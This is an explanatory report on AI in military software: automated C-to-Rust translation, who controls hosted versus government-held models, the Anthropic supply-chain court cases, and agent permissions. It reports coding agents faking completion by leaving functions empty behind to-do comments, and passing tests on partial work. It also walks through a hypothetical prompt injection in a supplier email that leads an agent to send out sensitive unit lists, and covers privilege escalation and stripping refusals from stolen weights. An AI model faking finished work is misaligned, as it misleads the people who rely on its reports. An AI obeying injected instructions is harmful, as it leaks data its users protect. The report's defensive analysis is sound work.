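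Rust is newer than C and runs about as fast. Its compiler, which turns source code into a program a computer can run, rejects code that could misuse memory, except in passages the programmer has marked "unsafe". Wallach cites an industry estimate that rewriting a billion lines of old code by hand would cost $1 trillion, or $1,000 a line. He told Hurley (2024) that neither civilian nor military organizations could afford to pay enough people to do it.

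### How a translation proceeds

*ORBIT* (Farrukh, Palit and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that guides ordinary coding agents through the translation. A conventional program first reads all the C files and maps which functions call which others. It then sorts the functions so that each comes after the ones it relies on, and groups functions that call each other in a circle.

Next, an agent builds a skeleton of the Rust program, with the data types and the name of every function but no working code inside the functions. It also translates the original tests. Another agent then fills in the functions one at a time. After each one, the system compiles the project, and if that fails, an agent repairs the errors. Once every function is in place, agents remove unsafe code, run the tests and repair whatever fails.

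The system also has to check that the agents did the work. Some models left a function empty and replaced the "unimplemented" marker with a to-do comment. When Farrukh and colleagues gave the job to an agent without this guidance, the resulting project compiled and passed its tests, but the agent had translated only 64.4 percent of the functions and 3 percent of the test cases.

Translating old code with AI does not recover the reasons behind it. Suppose a defense contract system rounds certain payments down. The rounding could come from a 1974 regulation or from a mistake made that year. If no documents survive, the code is the only specification, and a person who knows defense contracts has to decide which it is.

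### A translation that compiles and is wrong

Suppose a radar program measures how long ago it last saw a target by subtracting two readings of a millisecond counter. (The radar is fictitious.) The C function and an obvious Rust translation look almost the same:

```
C:     uint32_t elapsed(uint32_t now, uint32_t start) { return now - start; }
Rust:  fn elapsed(now: u32, start: u32) -> u32 { now - start }
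```

The counter has 32 bits, so it returns to zero after 4,294,967,295, which happens every 49.7 days. If the radar detected the target at 4,294,967,290 and the counter now reads 5, 11 milliseconds have passed. C's unsigned arithmetic wraps around as the counter does, so the C function returns 11.

The Rust function's behavior depends on the build settings. By default, a debug build, which developers use for testing, stops the program when a subtraction goes below zero, while a release build wraps around and returns 11. A careful Rust programmer would write `now.wrapping_sub(start)`, which returns 11 in both. A translation that used larger, signed numbers to be safe would return minus 4,294,967,285, which would put the radar's sighting of its target 50 days in the future. All of these versions compile and pass any test in which the counter doesn't reset between `start` and `now`.

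Real translations contain similar mistakes. *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (Hassnain, 2026) describes a C function that packs four bytes into one number by shifting each byte to its own position. In the Rust translation produced by a tool called Flourine, the shifts had no effect, so the code only added the bytes together. For the inputs 24, 211, 56 and 46, the C code returns 775,475,992 and the Rust code returns 337.

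Flourine's own check had caught this error and rejected the file, but its developers published the rejected version as a success. A military program could make the same mistake if it tested one version of a translation and released another.

### DARPA's TRACTOR program

DARPA announced its Translating All C to Rust (TRACTOR) program in July 2024, and work began in June 2025. The program aims to automate translation and match the quality and style of a skilled Rust developer's code, according to DARPA's *Translating All C to Rust*. It combines language models with two older techniques: static analysis, which examines code without running it, and dynamic analysis, which observes code as it runs.

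Six teams are taking different approaches, some based mainly on machine learning and others on programming-language theory. The University of Wisconsin–Madison, Berkeley, Edinburgh and Illinois share a $5 million award (Barrett-Wilt, 2025, *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future*). The research company Galois is working with Immunant, the University of Texas at Austin and the University of Pennsylvania on a two-part tool (Galois, *CRISP & CLEAR*). Galois and Immunant had already built C2Rust, a rule-based translator that produces mostly unsafe Rust. Intel researchers have published a tool for the program that tests equivalence at scale (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026, *IDEAS for TRACTOR*).

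MIT Lincoln Laboratory evaluates the teams independently. *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues, 2026) explains its methods and test sets, which are public. The teams get some of the test programs six months in advance but don't see the others before the evaluation.

Battery 01 contains small programs that should fit Rust fairly naturally. They don't request memory while running or do several things at once. Battery 02 adds programs that request and release memory, let several parts of the code change the same data, and choose which function to call as they run. Three larger projects accompany the batteries: a random texture generator, a cryptographic library, and a modified version of libgit2, which manages versions of source code and has around 100,000 lines.

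The laboratory scores each translation on correctness, safety, performance and style, in roughly that order of importance. A translation is correct if it produces the same output as the C program on every test. The laboratory does not claim that this proves the two programs equivalent.

Safety is hard to score because counting unsafe operations doesn't show whether the program needed them. One team produced a safe version of a function inside an unsafe wrapper, but the wrapper performed the whole computation itself and never called the safe version.

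The teams passed an average of 82.2 percent of the programs in Battery 01, according to Farrukh and colleagues, who cite the laboratory's evaluation. The best team passed 98.7 percent and the worst passed 48 percent. Only two of the six teams passed the program that tests integer underflow, the kind of subtraction in the radar example. Wallach said in early 2026 that it was too soon to call any team a winner or loser. Battery 01 is the easier battery, and a team that does well on its small programs might still struggle with libgit2, where code in one file often depends on memory that another file manages.

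### High scores and hidden defects

Farrukh and colleagues tested ORBIT on 24 C programs from CRUST-Bench, a public collection, most of them 1,000 to 4,000 lines long. All 24 translations compiled and 22 passed their tests. CRUST-Bench's own translation method, using the same main model, produced six translations that passed, and C2Rust produced five. So the agents' guidance made a large difference even without a better model. Only about 0.1 percent of ORBIT's lines were unsafe, compared with 69.6 percent of C2Rust's.

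ORBIT did less well on 13 of the hardest programs in TRACTOR's first battery, passing nine of them. In one failure, the C code calculated a power with 64-bit precision, but the similarly named Rust function used 32 bits, so the results differed slightly. Newer models would probably do better than those ORBIT used.

Hassnain's re-test is a reason to be careful with all such scores. He surveyed 34 AI translators and re-tested the 11 with runnable public releases of both the original C and the translated Rust. He found defective translations from all 11, with 160 defects in total, 93 of which produced wrong outputs or crashes on ordinary inputs. Of the defective translations, 86 had passed the tools' own checks, and in 81 of those cases the check had never compared the two programs on an input that would reveal the problem.

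The rate varied a lot between tools. Six of the 286 Flourine files he tested were defective, compared with 48 of 305 for VERT. The true numbers are probably higher, since his tests caught only 20 percent of the bugs he planted in one tool's programs. The tools that publish runnable results may also not be typical. An AI assistant sorted the defects, and a person checked a sample of 12 cases.

Scores can also be too low. *Beyond Translation Accuracy* (2026) examined 150 failed translations by older models and traced some to the test setup, such as a missing library setting or an unrealistic time limit.

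These results are for C and can't be applied to COBOL. A COBOL contract system typically stores money as exact decimal digits, so a translation that used ordinary floating-point numbers could make some payments wrong by a cent, an error that memory-safety scores would not detect.

### How to check that two programs behave alike

The simplest way to check a translation is to run the old program's tests on it. This can miss errors the tests don't cover, and Wallach notes that old code often lacks good tests. In Hassnain's study, one tool translated `tail`, a standard command that prints the end of a file. The tool's log records that the translation passed its tests, but it prints the last three lines when a user asks for the last three bytes.

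Engineers can also run the old and new programs on the same inputs and compare all their outputs. This helps when there are few tests, because nobody has to know the right answers in advance. But the method assumes the old program is correct, so if a translation fixes a bug, the comparison flags the fix as a defect.

It also misses any output that the engineers leave out of the comparison. One team translated the compression program bzip2 and, as the first step in checking the translation, ran a tool that salvages damaged files. The check passed even though every compressed file began with 5,000 stray zero bytes, and the ordinary bzip2 program cannot open those files.

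Fuzzing automatically generates large numbers of inputs, including strange ones that a person wouldn't think of. It is good at finding crashes, but it can't show that no bad input exists. The developers of Syzygy, another translator, reported that their Rust version of a compressor had passed a million random inputs of between 10 and 10 million characters. When Hassnain gave the Rust version an empty file, it wrote nothing, whereas the C program writes a short closing block.

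Formal proof can cover every possible input within stated limits, which no number of tests can do. However, it takes substantial resources for large programs, and it proves only the properties someone has specified. VERT used a formal tool to check a function that calculates n(2n − 1). The function's Rust translation calculates n² instead, so for n = 3 it returns 9 where the original C returns 15. The tool passed it, along with 20 other defective functions, because people had set up the check in a way that kept the comparison from running. A working comparison might still have missed the error, because the setup limited the C version to n = 0 and n = 1, where the two formulas agree.

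The password program is a problem for all of these methods. Its overflow is undefined behavior, meaning the C standard doesn't specify what should happen. A faithful translation would preserve the security hole. Okhravi and colleagues consider it most dangerous to change such behavior without involving a developer, and they currently leave known cases out of the automatic scores. Someone has to look at each case and decide what the program should do.

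A program office buying a translation can test the checks by planting errors in a good translation and counting how many the checks catch. Such a test had been reported for only one of the 34 tools in Hassnain's survey.

### Why weapon code is harder

Like the rewritten missile-fin function, translated code can return all the right numbers and still run too slowly on the weapon's own processor. Running the old and new versions side by side on an ordinary server won't reveal this problem.

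Weapon code also communicates with hardware through special memory addresses. On some devices, reading an address clears a warning signal. If the translated program reads it twice where the C read it once, the second read shows no warning. A test that replaces the device with ordinary memory would miss this error because both reads would return the same value. Rust code can access such addresses directly only in unsafe blocks, so some of the risk remains after translation.

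TRACTOR's current test batteries exclude programs that do several things at once and programs with embedded assembly code, both of which are common in weapons. The laboratory also defines a C program's correct behavior as whatever the program does when compiled with a modern compiler and run on the laboratory's test computers. A 30-year-old missile program may have used a different compiler and a processor with 16-bit integers, so the same source code could behave differently on the test bench and in the missile. The reference copy of the C program therefore has to run on the original processor or a very good simulation of it.

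Certification is another obstacle. According to Wallach, several vendors sell versions of Rust that qualify under a safety standard for cars, but in early 2026 they were still planning the equivalent for avionics.

A crash can also matter more in a weapon than on a website, because a missile in flight may not have time to restart. Safe Rust often stops the program when something goes wrong, which is usually better than letting an attacker overwrite memory. But Wallach mentions an outage at the internet company Cloudflare in November 2025 that began when a Rust program hit an unexpected empty value and stopped.

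### The Bun rewrite

A striking example of AI translation comes from a civilian project. Bun is a program for running and packaging JavaScript, which Jarred Sumner first wrote in the language Zig. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he used AI to move it to Rust in 11 days. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, so the move averaged nearly 49,000 lines a day, far more than the developers could have read closely. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* quotes Sumner's estimate that a small team would have needed a full year.

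Sumner is reporting on his own project. He discloses that Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, that he works for Anthropic, and that he used an unreleased Claude model for much of the work, so his employer benefits if the story impresses people.

Some of this has independent support. Willison (2026), an independent developer, looked inside Anthropic's Claude Code in July and found the names of 563 Rust source files from Bun. This is good evidence that the Rust version was already running on a great many computers, though Bun's developers had not yet included it in a regular release. The file names don't show how many new defects the translation introduced.

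Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, responded the next day in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (Kelley, 2026). He wrote that Sumner had tended to take on problems he wasn't yet equipped to solve, which led to mediocre engineering. Kelley has an interest in defending his language, but if he is right, some of Bun's earlier trouble came from how its developers wrote it, and a new language would fix only part of the trouble.

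The Bun rewrite suggests that $1,000 a line is too high an estimate for ordinary software. At that rate, rewriting Bun by hand would have cost over $500 million, many times what a small team costs in a year. But the rewrite is a poor guide to how long it would take to translate a weapon's software. Sumner wrote Bun's first line of Zig in 2021 and still leads the project, so he could recognize wrong behavior. The people who wrote the Pentagon's contract system in the 1960s have long since retired.

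### Translate it or leave it alone?

Leaving old code in place causes problems that grow over time. Seven of the 11 systems on GAO's list run with known security flaws that agencies can't fix without modernizing, and eight can't support current federal security methods. Agencies can reduce the danger by cutting a system off from other networks, as one has done, but that is less practical for software that has to exchange data with a command post.

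Replacing old software can go wrong too. The Department of Veterans Affairs abandoned three attempts to modernize its health records after 2001, and in 2025 most users at the first hospitals to get the fourth system were still dissatisfied. Of the 10 systems that GAO identified in 2019 as urgently needing modernization, agencies had modernized three by February 2025, including the Pentagon's, which was only 14 years old. These projects replaced whole systems rather than translating code, but a failed translation would also leave an agency paying for the old system after spending money on the new one.

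Old code may also have been in use for 30 years, and engineers know many of its faults. A translation lacks that history and may contain new errors in places where nobody has had trouble before.

An agency can translate its code in stages. Wallach suggests starting with parsers, the parts of a program that read incoming files and messages. Attackers can reach them most easily, and he thinks hand-written parsers may account for 80 percent of reported vulnerabilities in C and C++. Engineers could rewrite a radar's message parser in Rust and leave its timing code unchanged. TRACTOR's library tests are useful for this because they require the Rust version to be a drop-in replacement for the C version.

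Parsers are also easier to check, because engineers can feed years of recorded messages to both the old and new versions. The same approach would suit the 60-year-old contract system. The Pentagon could run the old and new programs together for a full fiscal year, pay contractors from the old one, and investigate every difference before switching over. That would take much longer than 11 days but would include year-end calculations that a shorter test could miss.

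## Who controls the model when a vendor hosts it and when the government holds it

Every AI tool described so far, from the chatbots on GenAI.mil to the agents that translate old code, sends its requests to a model running on somebody's computers. Whoever operates those computers can usually replace the model, read the requests, block some of the answers or shut off the service. A model's maker can therefore have a lot of power over a military user or almost none, depending on where the model runs.

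### Five ways to run a model

Suppose a logistics officer pastes 40 fuel reports into a chat window and asks for a summary. (The officer is fictitious, and contracts can change the details of each arrangement.)

If a user summarizes reports through a commercial vendor-hosted API, the reports travel over the internet to the vendor's computers. The vendor's software may screen her request, add standing instructions, run the model and screen the answer. The vendor's engineers can suspend her account or replace the model overnight, and after a replacement she might notice only that her summaries are shorter. She never receives the weights, so she can't keep the old version if she prefers it.

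A vendor-run government cloud works much the same way, except that its servers are separate from those of ordinary customers and meet the Pentagon's security rules. That protects the fuel reports better, but the vendor still operates the model. OpenAI, for example, promises that data from ChatGPT Mil stays in the government environment, but that promise doesn't cover who can change the model or its filters.

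An isolated classified cloud has no connection to the internet. The AI lab hands over a model file, someone moves it across a controlled gateway, and a cloud company runs it. The lab then has no live connection to the model, but the cloud company's administrators do, and the contractor whose software passes officers' questions to the model may have one too.

When the government holds the weights, the file sits on a machine that military administrators run. They choose when to replace the model, what to record and what to filter. They could also copy or retrain it, even if the contract forbids that. But if the software has to check a license with the vendor, the vendor can still stop the model by refusing. Administrators would notice such a check on an isolated network, because the model would fail as soon as they installed it. They could easily miss a license that expires on a fixed date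 until the day it runs out.

Open weights are model files that a developer publishes for anyone to download. The government can run its copy on its own machines, and the developer can't take that copy back. Foreign intelligence services can download the same files and study them for weaknesses.

| Arrangement | Who can replace the model | Who can cut off access | Who can read requests | Who controls the filters | Who can copy the weights |
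|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial API | Vendor | Vendor | Vendor, within its data policy | Vendor | Vendor |
| Vendor-run government cloud | Vendor, within the contract | Vendor | Vendor's authorized staff, if the contract allows | Mostly the vendor | Vendor |
| Isolated classified cloud | Government and cloud company, with a file from the lab | Government and cloud company | Government and its contractors | Government and its contractors | Cloud company, and anyone else with access to the file |
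| Weights on a government machine | Government | Government | Government | Government | Government |
| Open weights on a government machine | Government | Government | Government | Government | Anyone |

The government can also stop using a model under any of these arrangements, but how quickly it can do so depends on what it has built around the model. After President Trump's order of February 27, 2026, the General Services Administration, which buys for other agencies, immediately suspended Anthropic's models on its AI platform. The Treasury had removed them from its systems by the end of the following week. The Pentagon, which gave itself 180 days, still had some classified work on Claude in September. An agency that uses a chatbot only has to block it, but the Pentagon had to replace the model inside software that its commands were using during a war.

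### What Anthropic could do to Claude after delivery

Anthropic's lawsuits produced an unusually detailed public record of how much control a lab keeps over a model on military systems. Michael warned in his memorandum that Anthropic could alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic answered in an April court filing that it had no "kill switch" and could not see how the Pentagon was using the model, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026).

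The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic's part in deployment ends when it provides the model to the Pentagon or a prime contractor. The company can't see the prompts that military users write. When the Pentagon and the cloud providers test a new version, they give it prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with set baselines and people's answers. Anthropic responds to their feedback but doesn't run or supervise the tests.

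Claude Gov, the military version of Claude, has weaker safeguards than the commercial version. Anthropic trains the commercial version to follow human intentions, runs software that detects harmful activity and can sometimes intervene, and makes users agree to a usage policy. Claude Gov has a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't block anything. The usage policy banned mass surveillance, but only as a contract term. If an officer had used Claude Gov for that purpose, Anthropic would have had no direct way to find out and no technical means to enforce the ban.

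These facts come mostly from a sworn declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, who had an obvious interest in saying that his company was harmless. They are still good evidence because the Pentagon, which held the systems and could have contradicted him, offered no rebuttal and relied on his description of the testing in its own argument. The Pentagon also told the court that it was auditing Anthropic's existing technology for malicious or unintended intrusions, but it never claimed to have found any.

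Michael's memorandum also warned of drift, in which Claude would "degrade as new data is introduced" by Anthropic. New data can't change a static model, but the model can become less useful as the work changes. If the Army introduces a new fuel report in October, a model that Anthropic finished training in March wasn't trained on the form and may misread it. Administrators can often fix that by describing the form in the standing instructions, but fixing a general weakness in reasoning or coding requires a new model.

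The court's findings cover only Anthropic, so they don't rule out interference by an administrator at the cloud company or by a contractor that operates the surrounding software, as Palantir does for Maven. An isolated network removes the lab's access but not these companies' access, so the Pentagon still has to trust them.

### Two laws on supply chain risk

The D.C. Circuit also had before it Anthropic's denial of any back door, but it applied a different law when it ruled for the Pentagon in September.

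The older statute, at issue in the California case, concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or otherwise "subvert" it. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 concerns "any person" who may do the same to a product, extract data from it, "or otherwise manipulate" it. The 2018 act applies across federal purchasing, and challenges under it go straight to the D.C. Circuit, as Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains. So neither court was reviewing the other's decision. The D.C. Circuit majority wrote that it had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the older, narrower statute.

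Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, reasoned that training Claude to refuse certain tasks, as Anthropic does, counts as manipulating how the product works. He wrote that Anthropic admits it "encodes restrictions into Claude", according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Because the company did this openly, he considered the manipulation a "certainty" as well as a risk, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). He accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that its motives didn't matter under the 2018 act.

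Anthropic's lack of remote access didn't change the result. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority answered that the company shapes Claude again each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't rely on AI systems that stay "trapped in amber". The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had by then abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. For the majority, it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

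### How much power comes with the next version?

The majority was right that a customer can't keep one version forever. Rival militaries will use newer models, and a department that depends on one lab must eventually take that lab's next model or fall behind. If the lab trains the new model to refuse something the old one did, the department loses that capability.

But Anthropic can't install a new version of Claude on a classified network without the Pentagon's agreement. The Pentagon didn't contest in California that it decides when to deploy future Anthropic models, and it can keep the old model while it tests the new one or talks to another supplier. Any power the lab has through new versions therefore takes months to have an effect. Michael's memorandum was largely about faster emergencies, such as a model failing in the middle of an air campaign, when a commander would have minutes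 to respond.

It also matters whether the new restriction is open or hidden. Suppose Anthropic trained its next model never to help plan an attack by an autonomous drone. The first tester who asked for such a plan would see the refusal, and the Pentagon could decline to use the model. A model that gave subtly bad advice only in a real war would be much harder to detect, though whether a lab or an intruder could plant such behavior is a separate technical question. Most of the restrictions the majority described were open.

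The two courts seem to disagree about whether Anthropic's limits were in the software. The California court called the usage policy a purely contractual limit, while Katsas wrote of restrictions that the company encodes into the model. Both can be right, because Anthropic couldn't enforce its two bans from outside, but the training that makes a model decline some requests is part of the weights and is present in every copy. The refused prompts at the Centers for Disease Control, which the government repeatedly cited in California, involved the commercial model, so they are weak evidence about Claude Gov. The Pentagon could directly measure how often Claude Gov refuses by giving it a few hundred lawful military tasks.

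Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The words before "manipulate" in the 2018 act describe hostile acts, such as sabotage, so she read "manipulate" as covering only subversive or deceptive acts. In her view, Congress did not mean the act to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits the government dislikes. She warned that the company replacing Anthropic would also have to choose between accepting the Secretary's demands and risking a designation. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words describe different threats.

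Henderson's distinction is more useful for security than the majority's because the Pentagon can plan around a limit it has read in a contract, by buying a second model for that task, but not around sabotage it doesn't know about. Still, as the majority's reading implies, an officer whose tool refuses a task is equally stuck whatever the lab's motives.

### Contractors and commercial Claude

The majority's argument is stronger when applied to contractors. The evidence about Claude Gov concerns models on the Pentagon's own national security systems. An engineer at a missile company may instead use the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which Anthropic can replace, monitor and withdraw. The Pentagon doesn't control that engineer's account and may not know it exists.

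Anthropic's lawyer argued in May that the government could simply decline to buy a model that didn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The majority replied that the Secretary was entitled to "a clean break" and didn't have to examine every possible use of Claude by every prime contractor. The California court, however, found no sign in its own record that the Pentagon had considered milder measures, and noted that ordinary purchasing rules already have ways to exclude a subcontractor.

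Such a ban is also hard for contractors to apply. The rule forbids them to provide or use Anthropic's products "as part of the performance of the contract". National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* asks whether that includes an accounting system that runs on Claude, or another company's program with Claude built in. Code written with Claude for a weapon the contractor is delivering seems much more clearly covered. To comply, a contractor has to know which model answers each request in its engineers' editors, and some products let users switch models from a menu.

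Lawyers who advise contractors worry that the ruling covers far more than AI. The National Law Review article suggests that a company selling online software might count as a risk because it can cut off customers who don't pay, and an app developer because it can send updates. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer gives the example of a logistics contractor that refuses to send its employees into a war zone without enough protection. These cases are hypothetical, and in each one the Secretary must still find that exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure is reasonably available. But they show that the majority's definition does little to distinguish a dangerous supplier from an ordinary one.

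Anthropic filed its petition for rehearing on October 13, and the case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Such petitions rarely succeed, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the ban covers the Pentagon's systems and contractors' work for the Pentagon, but not the rest of the federal government.

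### OpenAI, Nvidia and the other suppliers

The government conceded in California that Anthropic's technology is no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. OpenAI, Google and xAI also train their own models and supply their successors, so replacing Claude leaves the Pentagon exposed to the same technical risks. But the Pentagon has gained more than one supplier that accepts its contract terms.

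Less is public about how much control those suppliers keep, partly because much of OpenAI's classified agreement is redacted. The California court, relying on a press article, describes an internal memo in which Amodei called a "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on "safety theater". He was writing about a rival on the day the Pentagon broke with his own company, so his opinion is weak evidence of how well the layer works, but the memo suggests that the two sides had discussed one.

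A safety layer normally means software around the model that checks requests and answers. If OpenAI operates and updates the layer, it could block a type of request the same day. It would have more day-to-day control than Anthropic had over Claude Gov, even though Anthropic insisted on the stricter contract. If the Pentagon or a cloud company runs the layer, OpenAI would have to persuade that operator to make any change. Training a model for the "minimal refusal rates" in the disputed contract text would change the model's weights, without involving an outside filter.

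Because customers can modify Nvidia's Nemotron models, the Pentagon could keep a copy indefinitely and retrain it on military documents. If Nvidia later objected to some use, it could decline to provide support or a better version, but it couldn't remove the model. Reflection had no released model in May, so the deal with it at first depended on the company supplying one later.

With an open model, testers can run millions of prompts without the developer knowing what they are looking for, and they can examine the weights as well as the answers. But nobody can read billions of weights like source code, so openness alone doesn't make a model trustworthy. When the Pentagon uses an open model, it also takes on work that a vendor would otherwise do. If the retrained Nemotron starts to misread fuel reports, Nvidia may reasonably reply that the Pentagon changed the model.

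### Fast fixes or a closed channel

A vendor that hosts a model can fix it quickly. When Anthropic learned that its commercial model was refusing the Centers for Disease Control's prompts, it worked with the government and outside partners to adapt the service. If someone discovers a prompt that makes a model reveal other users' documents, the vendor can block it for every customer within hours. If 30 bases hold their own copies, somebody has to warn 30 administrators, and the slowest may take weeks to block it.

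Replacing the model on a classified network takes longer still. Even if approval took just under three months, the pace suppliers reported in May, the classified copy would always be at least one version behind a lab that released a better model every two months. That lag may be acceptable for summarizing fuel reports, but it is a more serious handicap in finding software flaws, where an opponent may already be using the newer model.

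Hosting also lets the vendor watch for misuse. If someone steals an officer's account and asks for help breaking into a network, the vendor may recognize the pattern from attacks on other customers. The monitor on Claude Gov records a risk score for such a prompt, but only the Pentagon or its contractors could act on it, and only if somebody reads the scores. The Pentagon has a good reason to give up the vendor's monitoring, since a vendor that could read every prompt would learn which units were short of fuel and which targets they were interested in.

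The connection that lets a vendor repair a hosted model also exposes it to damage. An intruder who takes over the vendor's systems could change the model's instructions, read the requests or shut the service down for every customer at once. The vendor's management or a careless employee could do the same. On an isolated network, the intruder would have to put the change into a model file, wait for the Pentagon to accept that file and get it past the tests, and couldn't see whether the change had worked.

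Copies of the weights can also be stolen. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive. A thief with enough computing power could run the model without its outside filters and weaken its trained refusals with further training. Each base that holds a copy is another place to steal it from, so a lab has commercial as well as security reasons to prefer a few well-guarded data centers. Open weights are already public, but any version the Pentagon has retrained on secret documents may reveal some of what those documents contain.

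To run a model whose weights it holds, the government also needs specialized chips, electricity and cleared staff inside a secure building. A large cloud region can share these among thousands of users, but a ship or a small headquarters can't and would probably run a smaller model that makes more mistakes.

For office work on GenAI.mil, a hosted model makes sense because an outage means losing an afternoon of work and repairs come quickly. For a command post, an isolated model seems better despite its age, because a sudden change during an operation could get people killed. Administrators there should also keep the last approved version when they install a new one. Claude Gov is a static file, so if the new version refuses a necessary task, they can reload the old one without asking Anthropic, provided the contract and license still allow it.

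## What each integration can read, change and run

Keeping a model's weights on a government machine limits what the vendor can do to the model, but not what the model can access. An isolated model that can open every file on a secret network could do more damage there than a vendor-hosted chatbot that is given one pasted paragraph.

### Five permissions

Five permissions determine what a model can do. Read permission lets it receive the contents of files, records or messages. Change permission lets it alter data or program code. Run permission lets it start other software, and often includes the other permissions, because a command can delete a file or open a network connection. Send permission lets it pass information to another person or system. Approve or release permission lets it put something into effect, such as an order or a new version of a program.

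The table applies these to four of the placements described so far. "Documented" means a published source describes the ability, "inferred" means it follows from how the tool works or from the rules for its use, and "unknown" means the public evidence doesn't settle the matter. The row on coding agents follows the levels in the Department of War's guide, though a program doesn't have to use them all. The row on translation describes research systems such as ORBIT.

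| Placement | Read | Change data or code | Run commands | Send information out | Approve or release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office assistant on GenAI.mil | Documented: uploads, web pages, records the user may see | Documented for drafts; unknown for official records | Unknown: agents do tasks in several steps, with tools not listed | Inferred: web searches carry words from the request | Inferred: none, since a person must review drafts |
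| Language-model tool in Maven | Documented: uploads, an organization's data, detections | Unknown | Documented: assistants have tools; which ones is unknown | Unknown | Inferred: none for strikes, which a person orders in demonstrations |
| Coding agent | Documented: project files, test results | Documented: edits code and proposes the change | Documented: in an isolated environment | Inferred: code goes to wherever the model runs | Documented as possible, but the department advises against it |
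| Translation pipeline | Documented: the old program and its tests | Documented: writes the new program and its tests | Documented: compiler and tests | Inferred: code goes to wherever the model runs | Unknown for military use |

The office assistant's link to the War Data Platform lets it read more data. Queries normally don't change records, so the link is weak evidence that agents can change anything there.

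The most important unknown about Maven is which tools its assistants can use. The passages that CSIS quotes from Palantir's documents don't list them. Users can order a strike from the interface that includes the assistants, so it matters whether an assistant can operate those controls or only describe them. Maven's policy library for sharing intelligence is part of a feature that also sends approved products to allies' networks automatically. A person can catch the mistakes of the library's language model if it only helps staff find the right rule, but if its answer decides what is releasable, a mistake could send an ally a report it wasn't meant to receive.

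### How an agent gets its permissions

In the simplest arrangement, an agent acts through its user's account. When the user logs in, the software gives the agent a temporary credential, and other systems treat the agent's requests as the user's. GenAI.mil's link to the War Data Platform seems to work roughly this way, because the model receives only records that the user is allowed to see.

An agent that checks code every night has to run without anybody logging in, so an administrator gives it a service account, which is assigned to the software rather than to a person. Service accounts tend to have broad rights because the software that uses them works for many people. If the agent checks only its own rights before it answers, a clerk can use it to learn what is in files she can't open herself.

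A connector is software that links an agent to a particular system, such as a mailbox or a parts database. Each connector offers a fixed set of actions. If the parts database connector can only search and read, the agent can't delete a record through it, whatever the model outputs.

The least visible source of permissions is a stored credential, a password or key that a program keeps in a file so that it can log in to another program. A coding agent with permission to read a developer's files may find the key to the release server, which would let it release software even though nobody decided to allow that. Security engineers call this privilege escalation. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners in four allied countries list it among the risks in their joint guidance on agents, which CISA (2026) announced on May 1.

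Sharing an agent can expose files to people who aren't cleared to open them. Suppose a colonel's assistant builds an agent that summarizes personnel files and shares it with 12 colleagues. If the agent runs with the assistant's permissions, all 12 can use it to get information from files that only the assistant was cleared to open. Running it with each user's own permissions prevents this.

### More in an hour than in months

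An agent that inherits a user's rights can, on paper, do nothing that the user couldn't do. In practice, users have always had access to much more than they normally use. A supply officer with access to 40,000 records might open 30 on a busy day. An agent that opens one record a second would open 3,600 in an hour, as many as the officer would in 120 such days, and all 40,000 in a little over 11 hours.

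People in military offices keep access from old jobs, and shared folders stay open to whole headquarters. Offices have long been able to leave this alone without thinking about it because nobody has the time or curiosity to read everything. An agent told to "find anything relevant to the readiness report" has time to read every file it can open.

The speed of AI agents also makes a common security alarm less useful. Monitoring software can flag an account that suddenly opens thousands of files, as a spy copying a database would. Once agents routinely open that many files for ordinary reasons, security staff will probably raise the threshold or stop looking at the alerts.

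### How reading turns into action

Prompt injection lets an outsider use an agent's permissions. Suppose a sergeant who orders helicopter parts has an agent that answers suppliers' emails. This hypothetical agent has more permissions than the GenAI.mil agents described earlier. It can read her mailbox, search the parts database and send replies, all through her account.

An attacker takes over a supplier's email account and sends an ordinary question about a late gearbox. Below the signature, he adds a sentence telling any AI system that handles the message to include a list of all units waiting for the part.

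The surrounding program puts this email and the sergeant's standing instructions into the model's request as text. Developers can mark which part came from the sergeant and train the model to obey only that part, but this is a learned tendency that no rule in the software enforces. If the model follows the email's instructions instead, it writes a database search for every unit waiting for a gearbox. The database confirms that the sergeant may see the results and returns 14 units with grounded helicopters. The agent lists them in a reply and sends it.

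Every access check in this story worked correctly, and the attacker never broke into the database or stole the sergeant's password. He only needed an agent that could read outsiders' text, see something valuable and send it out. Removing any one of those abilities would stop this attack. If the agent could only draft replies, the sergeant could notice 14 unit names in an email about one gearbox. Limiting its searches to orders placed with that supplier would keep most of the list out of the email.

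A coding agent faces the same problem, because it reads documentation and error reports that strangers may have written. An instruction injected into that text could make the agent run a command as well as give a bad answer. This is a good reason to run the agent in an isolated environment with no stored keys or open internet connection.

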